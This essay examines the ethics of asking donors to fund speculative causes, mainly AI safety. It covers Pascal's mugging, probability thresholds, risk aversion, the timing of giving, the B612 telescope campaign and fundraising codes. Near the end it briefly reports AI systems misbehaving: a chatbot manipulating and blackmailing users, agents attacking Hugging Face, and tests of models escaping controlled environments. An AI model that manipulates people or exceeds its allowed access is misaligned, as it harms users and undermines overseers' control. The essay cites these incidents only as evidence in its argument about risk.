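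The case against fanaticism starts with the objection that it would require people to pay the mugger. Stein (2023), in *When We Don't Know What We Owe*, uses an older example, the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible results adds $1 to the expected winnings, so they are infinite. Yet a player who paid $200 to enter would lose money 127 times out of 128. Stein thinks paying that much would be irresponsible, and he quotes the philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith, who argues that practical reasoning needs some probability threshold below which people can ignore an outcome.

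It is hard to say how small a probability must be before it can be ignored. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, cites three proposed thresholds. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, suggested around 10^-5, or 1 in 100,000. The French mathematician Émile Borel suggested 10^-6, or 1 in a million. The philosopher Bradley Monton proposed 5 × 10^-16, or 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is two billion times lower than Borel's.

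Any threshold for ignoring small risks can also lead people to ignore risks that are large in combination. Someone who ignores every risk below 1 in a million will ignore ten million independent risks of 1 in 10 million each, although there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will happen. The person could add the risks together first, but then the answer depends on which risks are grouped together. Donors have the same problem when deciding whether to judge gifts separately or as a group.

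### A hundred dollars toward a billion

Greaves and MacAskill cautiously estimated that $1 billion of well-chosen spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. If the chance is proportional to the amount spent, a $100 gift has at least a 1 in a trillion chance of doing so.

In practice, charities can't turn every donation into an equal reduction in risk. If a charity needs $100,000 to hire a researcher, most $100 gifts won't affect whether it hires one, but perhaps one in a thousand will. The researcher's work has a 1 in a billion chance of preventing the catastrophe, so a donor who can't tell whether their gift is decisive still has a 1 in a trillion chance of preventing it.

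On these numbers, the gift does more good in expectation than $100 spent on nets only if the donor counts people who don't exist yet.

The table shows, for each threshold, what the St Petersburg game would be worth and the smallest gift to AI safety whose chance of success would be large enough to count.

| Proposed by | Ignore chances below | Value of the St Petersburg game | Smallest gift that counts |
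|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | 1 in 100,000 | $16 | $1 billion |
| Borel | 1 in a million | $19 | $100 million |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | $50 | 5 cents |

Under Borel's threshold, a large foundation would have a reason to fund AI safety but almost nobody else would, while under Monton's even someone giving a few dollars would have one. It would be odd if the same work were worth funding with one cheque for $100 million but not with a million cheques for $100 each, which suggests that it is a mistake to assess each gift separately.

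Greaves and MacAskill argue that the group is the right unit for judging the chance of success, and they compare the risk with ordinary precautions. Driving 500 miles carries about a 1 in a million chance of death, and nobody calls a driver fanatical for wearing a seat belt. On a five-mile trip the risk is only about 1 in 100 million, but drivers still buckle up. This makes sense as a habit because the risk adds up to about 1 in 1,000 over 500,000 miles.

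Voting is another common comparison. A voter in a closely fought American state might have a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, which is still 100,000 times the chance that the $100 gift succeeds. Despite such low odds, many people think it is reasonable to vote for the sake of the outcome, because an election affects so many people.

But all the voters together are certain to decide the election, and all the drivers who wear seat belts are practically certain to prevent some deaths. If ten million people each gave $100 to AI safety, their billion dollars would still have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing anything, on the cautious estimate. Grouping the gifts makes the chance ten million times larger but still leaves it small. Grouping would do even less for Pascal's mugger, who would be no more likely to have magical powers if everyone in the world handed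 him a wallet.

The group's chance of success also doesn't make an individual gift more effective. A donor who knows that nobody else will give is choosing whether to spend $100, not $1 billion. Lara Buchak, a philosopher who studies decisions under risk, leaves open whether donors should try to do the most good with their own money, taking everybody else's giving as fixed, or ask what people should do with all their donations together.

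A fundraiser who writes to a million people is trying to raise a large sum, so they should usually consider what all the donations together would achieve. But it would be misleading to quote the group's chance of success alongside the amount one person gives, as in "for just $100, you can take a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving the world".

### Is a 1% chance enough?

The $100 gift looks much better if the future is enormous, but Thorstad had argued that this depends on the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. He called the arguments for it inconclusive. In 2025 the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that they don't need to be conclusive. Whatever else a donor believes, a 1% credence (degree of belief) that the stakes are enormous makes them enormous in expectation, unless an equally serious possibility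 on the other side cancels them out. To rule out high stakes, Thorstad would have to show that the hypothesis was vanishingly unlikely.

This is correct as a point about expected value, and small credences can make a big practical difference. Using Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the future's size, a donor with a 1% credence in the hypothesis would expect AI safety work to save a life for about $100, far below the $4,000 for bed nets. With a credence of 1 in 10,000, the cost would rise to $10,000 per life, and nets would be the better buy unless the donor had other reasons to fund AI safety.

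In his reply, Thorstad calls Chappell's move the "nontrivial probability gambit". He thinks the time of perils hypothesis starts out implausible and that nobody has given enough evidence for it. Assigning it 1% without new evidence doesn't help, he argues, because anyone can do the same for a claim they like. He imagines a "time of carols", in which people spend the whole future tied up and listening to Christmas carols, which would make survival terrible. He thinks the right response is to call this absurd rather than look for an equally enormous good outcome to set against it. But once people argue about which futures are plausible, supporters of the time of perils have to argue for theirs too.

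He also thinks 1% is high for such a specific claim. The versions that lead to astronomical values usually need extinction risk to be 10% or 20% this century, to fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and to stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years. At most 100 incompatible stories about the future can have a 1% chance each, and people can invent far more than that.

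Finally, Thorstad objects to making the same move repeatedly. An advocate may use it to defend the time of perils, then a huge future population, then fanaticism, then the claim that duties to future people outweigh duties to people alive now. Each use gives up some of the expected value. If success depended on six such claims all being true, and each independently had a 1% chance, a 1 in 100,000 chance of success would shrink to 1 in 100 quadrillion, below even Monton's threshold.

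An advocate could restore the expected value by imagining a larger future. Thorstad quotes a passage in which Bentham's Bulldog starts with 10^52 future people, then suggests that each fixed addition of energy might somehow double the number of happy minds. Bentham's Bulldog wouldn't bet on this, but says that even a 1 in a trillion chance would raise the expected value far above the original figure. Like Bostrom's mugger, the advocate is increasing the prize to make up for a low probability.

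Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had badly misread him. He said he had used 1% to illustrate how expected value works, not to persuade anyone who thought the true probability was negligible. He was criticizing a published paper in which, he said, Thorstad treated "inconclusive" as enough to dismiss the hypothesis, without acknowledging that a 1% chance would suffice. He had also explicitly allowed for bad futures that cancel out good ones, but he didn't think the time of carols was remotely as credible as the time of perils.

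Another commenter told Chappell that the two philosophers must really disagree about the probability. The commenter would probably side with him if Thorstad put it below about 1 in 10,000. Chappell insisted that Thorstad had made a mistake in reasoning, and quoted his statement that the hypothesis was "probably false" as evidence. Chappell is right that a hypothesis can be probably false and still matter enormously, and his original point didn't require him to prove that 1% was the correct figure.

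Someone asking for money has to justify more than Chappell did. He could address readers who already shared his rough sense of the probability, but an appeal also reaches people who don't. If they think the chance is 1 in a million, telling them how much would follow if it were 1% doesn't help. The advocate has to give them a reason to raise their estimate, which is what Thorstad was asking for.

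### Donors who dislike risk

Fanatics and their critics often both assume that, at least for ordinary probabilities, the best choice is the one with the highest expected value. Buchak rejects this. She thinks it can be rational to give bad outcomes more weight than they get in an expected value calculation.

*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) explains Lara Buchak's theory, in which a person evaluates an option by starting with the value of its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious person's function shrinks small chances the most. If it raises each probability to the power of 1.5, a 10% chance gets a weight of about 3%. Pettigrew's example is a birdwatcher who would rather be sure of seeing 4 new species than have a 10% chance of seeing 100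 and otherwise see none.

Buchak has applied risk aversion to giving by comparing programmes with the same expected value. Some, like bed nets, reliably do a modest amount of good. Others work like insurance by making a disaster less likely, as a campaign against nuclear weapons might. Others, such as her example of colonising Mars, are more like lottery tickets, with a small chance of making the future much better. Risk-averse donors care most about the worst cases, so they rank insurance first, nets next and the lottery ticket last. Nets rank below insurance because they do little to prevent a nuclear war, though people often assume that a cautious donor should choose them.

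The case for nets is stronger if the donor also dislikes not knowing the probabilities. Suppose nets are sure to add 1 unit of value, while a disaster-prevention programme could add from 0 to 2 in expectation, depending on which estimate of its effect is right. A donor who gives three quarters of the weight to the worst estimate and one quarter to the best would value the programme at 0.5, less than the nets. This reason for choosing nets does not apply if everyone knows the probability.

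Pettigrew's model includes a future worse than extinction, in which humanity survives for a billion years in misery. He gives extinction within a century a 1 in 100 chance, a billion very happy years 1 in 100,000, and a billion miserable years 1 in 10 million. The miserable future is exactly as bad as the happy one is good. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to a mediocre future, which is worth far less than the happy one. Preventing extinction proportionally raises the probability of every future in which humanity survives. Because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, this greatly increases expected value.

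For the cautious birdwatcher, though, the happy future has a weight of about 3 in 100 million, and the miserable one about 15 in 100 million. The miserable future counts nearly five times as much, although it is far less likely. The birdwatcher should therefore rank a charity that brings about a peaceful end to humanity first, doing nothing second, and preventing extinction last.

Pettigrew argues that this might apply even to people who aren't cautious themselves. He imagines a mountaineer leading seven roped companions toward a dangerous section, with no time to consult them. Five of the eight would accept the risk of serious injury to reach the summit, and three would rather go down. He thinks the leader should turn back, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to those most averse to the risk of harm. Decisions about the future of humanity affect everyone, so they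 may call for similar caution.

He doesn't advise anybody to hasten extinction, and he leaves open what to conclude. Many readers will decide that something must be wrong with the values he used in the model. Stein takes the result as a reason to ignore remote possibilities. In the model, the charity also can't make the miserable future less likely relative to the happy one. A project that reduced the chance of a permanent dictatorship could do that, so a cautious donor might have an excellent reason to fund it.

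Buchak and Pettigrew disagree less than it first seems. Preventing extinction is insurance if extinction is the worst thing that can happen, but it is partly a gamble if survival might lead to something much worse. An advocate can't settle which is the case by saying that the risk is small or that the stakes are large.

### Planning for the next offer

A donor could try to avoid bad gambles by deciding in advance how to respond to them. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue to see whether this works. Pascal tells his friend Arnauld about a bargain he thinks is wonderful, and Arnauld warns him that a gang is robbing people who maximise expected value. Pascal sees no problem, since every robbery will leave him better off in expectation. Arnauld then asks how well Pascal can judge tiny probabilities in a dark alley.

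They imagine that half of all muggers have a 1 in 10^16 chance of being honest and the other half a 1 in 10^20 chance. Pascal can't tell which kind he has met, so he guesses. Each mugger hears his guess and promises just enough to make the offer look 50% better than keeping the wallet. If Pascal guesses the higher probability, there is an even chance that his guess is too high, so the offer is really worth only about three quarters of the wallet and he should plan to refuse it. If he guesses the lower one, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, and there is an even chance that his guess is too low. The offer is then worth about 7,500 wallets, so he should plan to accept.

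Pascal ends up planning to turn down the muggers who seem most honest and pay the ones who seem least honest. Planning for his own errors can change which offers he accepts, but he will always accept one if the promise is large enough, so such planning is a poor defence against fanaticism.

Russell sees more practical use for it when the person asking is sincere. Arnauld imagines future donors choosing between nets that prevent fevers and "magical machines" that might help far more people. Nobody is trying to rob these donors, but they may still overestimate small probabilities. Even if their estimates are as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high, they will be too high on average. For example, if the true probability is 10^-15, estimates of 10^-16, 10^-15 and 10^-14 average 3.7 times the true value. Donors who know they make such errors can plan to lower their estimates, though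 the right correction depends on the mistakes they make.

### An argument anyone could use

The gang in Russell's story has noticed that some people will pay for large enough promises. In 2012, the computer scientist Nick Szabo warned about "Pascal's scams", movements that benefit from the same weakness, in a post that Less Wrong readers discussed under the title *[LINK] Nick Szabo*. He argued that outside a lottery, a low probability is almost always a sign of poor evidence. A supposed 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion may therefore not justify spending nearly $1 million worth of effort on it, even if it seems to. He had also written that sceptics don't have to disprove a half-plausible catastrophe or "cough up substantial funds" to fight it just because someone has thought it up.

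The argument that a huge benefit justifies a tiny chance of success is easy to make. It requires only a large enough number, not a laboratory, a track record or even a good explanation. Scammers therefore have a strong incentive to use it, and they will use it alongside people who sincerely believe what they are saying. A reader of Yudkowsky's original post worried that if he ever gave in to such an argument, word would spread and he would never stop facing similar demands.

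Readers of Szabo's post objected that the Singularity Institute had rejected this argument and considered the danger quite probable. One critic answered that the Institute's success in preventing the danger also had to be probable, and that this seemed far less likely. Another reader suggested a useful way to recognise a Pascalian argument. Someone who says, "I think this is impossible, but I can't be completely certain, so I have to give it some chance," is making one, but someone who has a definite idea of how a project might work and thinks it probably won't is not.

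An advocate shouldn't ask for money using an argument that would support any cause with large enough stakes. Even if fanaticism is true, the argument gives a donor no reason to choose this charity over another that promises more. To show why the money should go to AI research and not to Pascal's mugger, the advocate has to compare how likely each is to succeed, which takes evidence about the work itself. An advocate can check an appeal by imagining that the chance of success were a million times smaller. If they would still make the same case and just quote a larger future population, the appeal doesn't depend on whether the work is any good.

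Donors who have thought about fanaticism and accept it can still reasonably give to a project with a 1 in a trillion chance of success, and a charity can reasonably ask them to. But most people wouldn't pay Pascal's mugger. If a charity tells them only the expected number of lives saved, and not that this number comes from a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, it may get them to act on a principle they would reject if they saw it.

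Charities that rely on this principle also give donors a reason not to trust them. Stein describes an organisation that raises money for public health and education, then decides during the year that research on advanced AI would do more good. If it cares only about consequences, it will move the money and break its promise to the donors. If it also accepts fanaticism, a very small chance of a large enough benefit would be enough to justify this.

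Many advocates don't need to rely on a tiny chance of success. If they think that $1 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people, they can defend that estimate and ask donors to join a group effort that is unlikely to succeed but far from hopeless. In expectation, the money would save eight million living people at $125 each, without counting anyone in the distant future.

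## When is it too early to ask for money?

Even if an advocate can defend an estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, some people may say it is too early to ask for money. They usually mean one of three things.

People who say it is too early to ask for money may mean that the evidence for the danger is too thin. Only evidence about the danger itself can settle that, such as a record of smaller accidents of the same kind, or an argument that outside experts have tried and failed to refute.

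People who say it is too early to ask for money may mean that the money can't buy any useful work yet, even if the danger is real. A charity can answer this objection by naming a project, the people who would do it, and a result that an outsider could check within a few years. When the Singularity Institute said in 2011 that it had no immediate plans for more money, it was too early for new donors to give, whether or not AI was dangerous.

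Or they may mean that the money would do more good later. To settle this, a donor has to weigh the knowledge and investment returns they would gain by waiting against the harm the delay would do.

Answering one of these complaints doesn't answer the others. For example, new evidence that AI is dangerous isn't a reason to think that a particular charity can make it safer.

### The case for waiting

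The usual argument for waiting assumes that we know little about the danger now and will know more later. It also assumes that we will learn this in time to act, whether or not donors pay for the research, and that we will lose little in the meantime.

We will usually know more later, and this can matter enormously. The 2026 essay *Shouldn’t we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?* imagines people in the 1890s who foresaw bombs that could destroy a city and worried that one would go off by accident. They could have done almost nothing about it because nobody knew the physics, whereas engineers in the 1940s could do a great deal. The essay suggests that work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, could likewise be millions of times more cost-effective in the future if AGI is decades away.

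Discounting the value of current safety work by a factor of a million requires near certainty that today's knowledge is useless. If there is a 10% chance that AGI will grow out of current methods, safety work on those methods is worth about a tenth of what it would be if we knew they were the right ones, which is a substantial discount but far smaller than a factor of a million.

The premise that we will learn enough in time is weaker. If the catastrophe is extinction, proof would come too late for anybody to use it. Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), thinks the uncertainty about when AI will transform the world is unlikely to clear up until it is upon us, when only crude responses will be left. He compares officials who pick a convenient date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because experts also find it credible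 that it won't.

Advocates sometimes overstate this reply. Evidence short of proof can arrive early, as it did with the AI break-ins of 2026. A donor who prefers to wait should therefore say what they are waiting for, and check that waiting for it would leave enough time to do the work.

Donors should also ask what evidence they expect to see. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in 2023 that a person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% can't consistently think it more than 10% likely that they will ever put it at 10%, so if they will give only at 10%, they should expect never to give. If they feel sure that the next generation of AI will frighten them, they should raise their estimate now.

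Somebody also has to pay for the research that would improve the estimates. Any one donor can leave this to others, but if every donor does, the research won't get done. This is a good reason to fund research into whether the danger is real, but not to fund projects that assume it is.

### Ignorance is not an argument for either side

Some people conclude from "nobody knows" that "we're probably safe". In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution (MR), that nobody could foresee where AI would lead, just as nobody had foreseen the effects of printing. He called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine, and thought society should "take the plunge". The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine.

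Alexander imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody could say what it would do, but few people would conclude that it was harmless. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want wouldn't justify putting the chance of an attack at 1%, because nothing makes the hundred possibilities equally likely.

History doesn't give an obvious probability either. No major invention has killed everybody, but Alexander counters that smarter human species have repeatedly replaced earlier ones. Anyone who relies on one of these comparisons has to explain why it fits AI better than the other.

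Cowen had a better point than the one Alexander attacks. Disasters are easier to describe than the ways a society adapts to them, so people who think about disasters for a long time may become too pessimistic. That is a reason to lower an estimate of the risk, but it doesn't show that the estimate should be close to zero.

Alexander also claims that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, but this can't be right in general. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" would each get 50%, for a total of 150%, even though at most one can be true. His own estimate of 33% for extinction comes from years of thinking about the question, which is a much better basis than ignorance.

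The opposite fallacy is to argue that we must pay because we don't know. The 2026 essay on AGI gives the example of a request for $100,000 to study how the *Tao Te Ching*, a Chinese classic, could make AI safer, just in case it saves the world. A donor who takes the danger very seriously can still refuse, because nothing suggests that the study would help. Fundraisers should give a reason to think their project would reduce the chance of disaster, just as sceptics should give a reason to think that chance is low.

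### Paying to find out

Uncertainty about a project can make it worth paying for more information even when the project isn't worth funding. Suppose a $1 million programme has a 10% chance of producing $5 million of benefit and otherwise produces nothing. Its expected benefit is $0.5 million, so it loses $0.5 million on average.

Now suppose that a $50,000 study would reliably reveal whether the programme would work. Nine times out of ten the answer is no, and the donors have lost only the price of the study. One time out of ten they go on to run the programme and gain $4 million. The net value of the study is

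10% × ($5 million − $1 million) − $50,000 = $350,000

An advocate could reasonably ask for the study but not, at this stage, for the programme.

However, studies take time. The next table includes the effect of delay, on the assumption that starting late halves the programme's benefit.

| Chance that the programme works | Fund it now | Study first, no cost of delay | Study first, half the benefit lost |
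|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$0.5 million | $0.35 million | $0.1 million |
| 30% | $0.5 million | $1.15 million | $0.4 million |
| 50% | $1.5 million | $1.95 million | $0.7 million |

If the programme has a 30% chance of working, the donors should study it first unless delay would reduce the benefit by more than about 43%, in which case they should fund it at once. If the chance is only 10%, the programme isn't worth funding untested, however harmful the delay. If delay would then reduce the benefit by more than 70%, the study isn't worth paying for either, and the donors should keep their money. So "there is no time to investigate" is a good argument only for a project that would be worth funding without an investigation.

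The study also has to be fairly reliable. Suppose the programme has a 10% chance of success and delay costs nothing. If the study is right only 80% of the time, both for programmes that work and for those that don't, its net value falls from $350,000 to $90,000. At 70% accuracy it loses $40,000, because most of the programmes it approves will fail.

No study can show whether AI research will prevent an extinction, but donors can often pay for information about part of the question, such as an outside specialist's review of the research. Karnofsky's conversations with AI researchers were a cheap way to find out whether experts had good reasons for ignoring the danger, and they were useful because he was prepared to act on either answer.

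### A telescope paid for by donations

A telescope that searches for dangerous asteroids also provides information, but costs much more. In June 2012 the B612 Foundation, a Californian nonprofit led by the former astronaut Ed Lu, announced plans to build one called Sentinel. SpaceNews reported that the foundation expected the telescope to cost $450 million and planned to raise the money privately, as a university might for a new building.

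NASA agreed to let Sentinel use its network of radio antennas and to help plan the observations and analyse the data, provided that B612 met a series of milestones. NASA paid B612 nothing, but Scientific American valued the promised help at roughly $30 million. The schedule called for a preliminary design review in October 2013 and a launch in December 2016.

The foundation wouldn't say how much it had raised for Sentinel. In its tax filings, it reported total revenue of about $1.2 million in 2012 and $1.6 million in 2013, and spending of more than $1.5 million in 2013. At the 2013 rate, it would have needed about 280 years to raise $450 million, even if it had saved all its revenue for Sentinel.

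By July 2014 B612 had met none of the milestones, and in August 2015 NASA ended the agreement. A NASA spokesman, quoted by NASA Watch, said that the agency could "no longer afford to reserve funds" for the project. NASA had already spent about $200,000 and 500 hours of staff time on it. The next month NASA chose NEOCam, a rival telescope proposal, as one of five missions for further study, with $3 million for each. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Terminates Space Act Agreement with B612 Foundation for Sentinel Spacecraft*, B612 said it would continue with Sentinel uninterrupted, but the telescope never flew. NEO Surveyor, which grew out of NEOCam, is due to launch in 2027.

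There was enough evidence of the danger to ask for money. About 363,000 near-Earth asteroids were as big as the one that exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908, and astronomers had found only 565. In 2005 Congress had told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, and NASA expected to miss the deadline.

Early gifts to B612 were useful mainly if enough others followed. A tenth of the $450 million wouldn't buy a telescope that found a tenth of the asteroids, whereas a tenth of the money for bed nets buys a tenth of the nets. B612 could have reduced this problem by asking for pledges that fell due only when the total was within reach. Its spokeswoman said that it had announced Sentinel only because nobody else was dealing with the problem of asteroids, and that it would support anyone else who built such a telescope. On that view, donors eventually got what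 they wanted, though not because of a telescope they had paid for.

During the campaign, the B612 Foundation made a disputed claim about the danger. At an event in April 2014, it presented data on what it called the "surprising frequency" of asteroid impacts (B612 Foundation, 2014). Sensors designed to detect nuclear tests had picked up 26 explosions between 2000 and 2013. According to the text of *B612 Impact Video* (B612 Foundation, 2014), they ranged from 1 to 600 kilotons, compared with 15 for the Hiroshima bomb. In *Astronauts to Reveal Sobering Data on Asteroid Impacts*, Major (2014) announced that large impacts were three to ten times more common than people had thought, and that only "blind luck" had prevented a catastrophe.

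Koberlein (2014) replied the next day in an astronomy blog post, *Hit Me*, that the reality was much less sensational, and mentioned that B612 was raising money for its telescope. B612 itself conceded that most of the asteroids had exploded too high to do serious damage on the ground. Scientific American's *Heads Up! Thirteen Years Of Asteroid Impacts On Earth* described the recent impacts as perhaps a slight uptick, probably caused by the partial break-up of a larger body a million years ago.

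The measurements were real, but the comparison with Hiroshima suggested a danger to cities that most of these explosions had never posed. The comparison was also unnecessary, because the number of undiscovered asteroids was a better argument for a telescope. B612 seems more careful now. *New Paper Tackles Misinformation About Asteroid Impacts* (Kennedy, 2026), published on the B612 website, promotes a paper on correcting exaggerated claims of this kind.

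### How much does "just in case" justify?

The 2026 essay on AGI accepts that society should spend something on the danger in case it is real. It proposes starting with a few million dollars for academics to investigate from scratch which technologies might lead to AGI, when they might do so, and whether AGI would be dangerous. The academics would publish in peer-reviewed journals and be free to conclude that there was nothing to worry about. Funding would rise if evidence of danger accumulated.

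AI safety funders, by contrast, expect to give roughly $1.8 billion in 2026, about 600 times a $3 million research budget. The essay argues that much of this work rests on assumptions that should be investigated, including that AGI is likely within a decade and will be very hard to make safe. According to the essay, the evidence for these beliefs is mostly philosophical arguments, opinion surveys, and impressions of how fast AI is improving. The essay also compares the people who hold these beliefs to a religious movement, but this is irrelevant because their behavior doesn't determine whether the beliefs are true.

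The essay is right that precaution alone can't justify a project built on so many specific assumptions, but its budget is harder to defend. It compares AGI research with asteroid telescopes, volcano monitoring and surveillance for new diseases. These all gather information, which can be expensive, as the price of the Sentinel asteroid telescope shows.

Some AI safety work is also closer to what the essay recommends than its description suggests. Researchers who test whether a current model will break out of a controlled environment are investigating a danger, and they don't have to assume that AGI is near. The essay's argument is much stronger against projects that would be useful only if AGI arrived soon and in the form its designers expected.

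Waiting for evidence before expanding a field also has a drawback, because a funder can't hire a thousand trained researchers in the month after an alarming discovery. Some of the money has to be spent before the evidence arrives so that people are ready to use that evidence.

### Which work should come first?

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord tried to work out which kinds of work lose value when people do them early. He began with what he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may discover that another risk mattered more, that another approach was better, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. In any of these cases she would have achieved more by working later, so later work is worth more, other things being equal.

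Other things often aren't equal. A movement heading in the wrong direction should find out before it puts more effort into the wrong plan. Skills and sound management are worth acquiring early because people can use them for longer. An hour spent recruiting others could plausibly produce a hundred hours of their work later. Ord also considers research with stages that must be done in order, but he is least sure how much this matters.

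He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much early on. These rough judgements relied on surveys in which experts' median date for human-level AI was 2040 or 2050. He also allowed that people may need to do some research early to find out whether a risk is credible, to earn academic respect, or to keep a movement going when it would otherwise have nothing concrete to show.

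Parts of this argument are convenient for fundraisers because they can justify spending donations on recruitment and more fundraising for many years. But the recruits are valuable only if somebody eventually does useful work. As Ord warned, fast growth can also damage a movement by changing its values or making it more likely to collapse. A charity that asks for money to grow should be able to say what the larger organisation would do and when it would start.

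By 2026, Ord's median estimate for the arrival of AI that transforms the world was 2038, with an 80% chance that it would come between 3 and 100 years from then. With perhaps twelve years left instead of 25 or 35, he has less reason to put off specific research. But because the range is so wide, he recommends preparing for both early and late arrival. He says governments and academics should prepare more for an early arrival, while people already in the field may be focusing on it too heavily and neglecting projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a new research field.

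### Why not invest the money?

Ord asks which work to fund early, while the economist Philip Trammell questions whether donors should spend most of their money in their own lifetimes. $1,000 invested at 5% a year grows to about $130,000 in a century and $17 million in two.

In an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, Trammell gave two further reasons for waiting. The first is that later donors will know more, just as today's donors know about bed nets and those of 1820 didn't. The second is that the present is unlikely to be the time in all of history when money can do the most good.

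*Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) concludes that, on standard assumptions, patient donors should invest most of their money in most circumstances. Trammell also expects less patient donors to cover present needs. In the simplest versions of the model in his *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), patient donors spend nothing early on and impatient ones spend nothing later. He helped develop the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which aimed to raise $100 million to invest for the future (Inside Philanthropy, 2021).

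One objection is that the money may not survive. Trammell mentions the waqfs, charitable trusts under Islamic law, which lasted for centuries and came to own a large share of several economies before governments or wars ended many of the trusts. A fund's later trustees may also stop caring what its founder wanted. Trammell subtracts these risks from the interest rate. With a return of 5%, a yearly chance of slightly under 5% of losing everything would cancel the expected gain.

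*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* raises a different objection. A donor with $10 billion could invest it for a century and then give it to poor people, but could also give it to poor people now and let them invest it. If the recipients would rather spend it, that suggests they need it more today. This is a strong argument about cash gifts, but it doesn't apply to research on extinction, since nobody can receive the money on humanity's behalf and decide whether to save it.

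A high risk of extinction doesn't always favour spending now. If humanity had a 1% chance of dying out each year and nobody could change that, a patient donor would lose only about one percentage point of annual return. Spending becomes urgent when it can reduce the risk. Trammell agreed that donors have a "fleeting opportunity" they shouldn't pass up if transformative AI is coming soon, but he found the answer ambiguous if it is more than a decade away. *Some takes on patient philanthropy* draws on modelling work suggesting that funders of AI risk research should have been spending faster.

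Over ten years, investment returns will usually matter less than the other reasons to give now or later. A donor who waits that long and earns 5% a year has 63% more to give, while Ord thought that better knowledge could make the same research ten times as valuable. If the catastrophe happens in the meantime, the savings are worth nothing. A charity asking for money this year should therefore explain what it can do now that it couldn't do as well later.

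### Did events prove the early AI appeals right?

Supporters of the Singularity Institute can point to events since 2012. In 2023 Carlsmith listed developments that seemed to him to match what people worried about AI had said. Microsoft's chief executive declared that a race had begun, its Bing chatbot tried to manipulate and blackmail people, and hobbyists set AI agents loose on the internet. In 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for several days. Ord cites Helen Toner's recollection that people with "long timelines" used to see no sign that AGI would arrive within 30 years, and so thought it was too early to work on controlling advanced AI. Many people with long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which used to count as short.

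Donors in 2010 had none of this evidence. They could know that people would probably build very capable AI eventually, that nobody had a reliable way to give it safe goals, and that hardly anyone was working on the problem, but not how soon it would matter. According to Carlsmith, the findings that made rapid progress predictable came in 2017 or 2020, long after the first appeals. XiXiDu was therefore right in 2010 to ask for better support for claims about the danger, even though the danger now looks more credible.

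The incidents fit the Institute's general warning that a capable system may do harmful things its makers never intended. But they don't show that such a system would probably kill everybody unless its builders had first proved it safe. They also haven't confirmed that a system would jump suddenly to general superiority, which Karnofsky thought was necessary for the Institute's theory to be useful.

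Suppose a donor in 2010 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and thought that attacks like the one on Hugging Face were three times as likely if the danger was real as if it was not. After the attack, the donor should raise the estimate to about 14%. That is a big change, but it makes a donation less than three times as valuable. People disagree far more about how much of the risk a dollar removes, and the attack doesn't help resolve that disagreement.

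The Institute's forum and Summits may have been a better use of money than its technical research, since Open Philanthropy still doubted in 2016 that the research would do much to reduce the risk. The forum and Summits drew in philosophers and donors, and one early donor, Jaan Tallinn, now gives around $30 million a year for AI safety. Karnofsky had counted such work against the Institute, but by Ord's reasoning recruitment was one of the best uses of early money.

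Even this is uncertain, because nobody can test what would have happened that decade without the Institute. Many of the same people might have become involved a few years later as AI progressed, and some of the attention may have helped to speed up the technology.

The early fundraisers were right that the danger deserved money, but that doesn't justify the estimate of eight lives per dollar or show that donors who held back were foolish. The Institute could easily have defended a more modest request at the time, such as money for the independent review that XiXiDu had said was missing. That review would have cost very little compared with the Institute's yearly budget.

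## What should an appeal disclose?

A charity has to decide how much of its reasoning to show donors, even when it asks for a modest sum. Professional codes and the law settle part of this, but they work best for claims that somebody can check.

### What fundraisers already owe

The Association of Fundraising Professionals (AFP) can expel members who break its standards, one of which requires all fundraising material to be accurate. The guidelines in AFP's *Code of Ethical Standards* (2024) say that appeals should include only facts the charity can document. They call "Your contribution will save a life" a misrepresentation and suggest "You can help save a life" instead. They also say a charity shouldn't threaten to close without donors' money if it could carry on with fewer staff. By this standard, "each dollar saves eight lives" would fail, regardless of how Anna Salamon's listeners understood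 her warnings.

The *Donor Bill of Rights* (1993), a statement of principles for charities from AFP, AHP, CASE and the Giving Institute, gives donors the right to know whether the person asking is a volunteer, an employee or a hired solicitor, and to get "prompt, truthful and forthright answers" to their questions. XiXiDu, who was given a reading list, could have cited the right to answers. The University of Waterloo's copy, *Donor bill of rights*, includes a right to know how a charity intends to use donations and whether it has the capacity to use them effectively, which is close to asking about its room for more funding.

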